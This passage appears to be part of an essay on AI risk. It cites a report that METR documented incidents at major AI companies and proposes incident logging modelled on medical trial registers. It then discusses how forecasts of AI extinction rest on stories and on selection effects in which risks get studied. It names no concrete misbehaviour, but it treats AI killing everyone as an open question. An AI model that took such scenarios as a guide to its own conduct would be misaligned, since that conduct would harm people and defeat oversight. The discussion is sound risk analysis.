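The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Such a log could work like the trial registers used in medicine if companies also recorded how many runs they had carried out and logged incidents before seeing which ones looked embarrassing.

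### Worries that are hard to clear up

The central claims about extinction concern systems that nobody has built, so incidents can test them only indirectly. In 2026, a critic within effective altruism complained that many forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon rely on stories. A story can make a chain of events feel inevitable, but another writer can give the same story a different ending. Numerical models don't necessarily solve this problem. The critic compared them to rival politicians' budgets for a railway, which reach opposite conclusions because each side chooses its own assumptions about passengers and jobs.

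The critic also objected to using evidence about one thing as evidence for another, such as treating fast progress on programming tests as proof of fast progress everywhere. The objection is fair, but forecasters can be right even when their published reasons are poor. People who distrusted dramatic forecasts would have done badly on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. The expectation that the world will keep changing slowly can also be a story, and an outsider can ask its supporters for dated predictions too.

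A different kind of selection affects which risks people worry about. bgarfinkel, on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Many threats seem to deserve something like a 10% probability when people first hear of them. If researchers could examine each one clearly, they would become less worried about nine in ten. They can do this for some threats, such as climate change, where they can use tested models and records of past temperatures. For AI, they have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may differ greatly from future ones.

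Suppose people start with ten such threats, and researchers find out whether five of them are serious. On average, 4.5 of those five will turn out to be minor and 0.5 serious. Each of the other five will still have a 10% chance of being serious. Most of the threats people still worry about will then be ones that are hard to study, even though these were no more dangerous at the start than the ones researchers studied.

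bgarfinkel didn't conclude that the remaining worry is irrational. A threat that nobody has managed to analyse still deserves its original 10%, which may be more than enough reason to work on it. But people disagree about the original figure. Those who ask what would look different if AI *weren't* going to kill everyone seem to start near 50% and want evidence to bring them down, while bgarfinkel starts low and wants arguments to bring the figure up. With so little decisive evidence, two people can read the same record carefully and still finish far apart.
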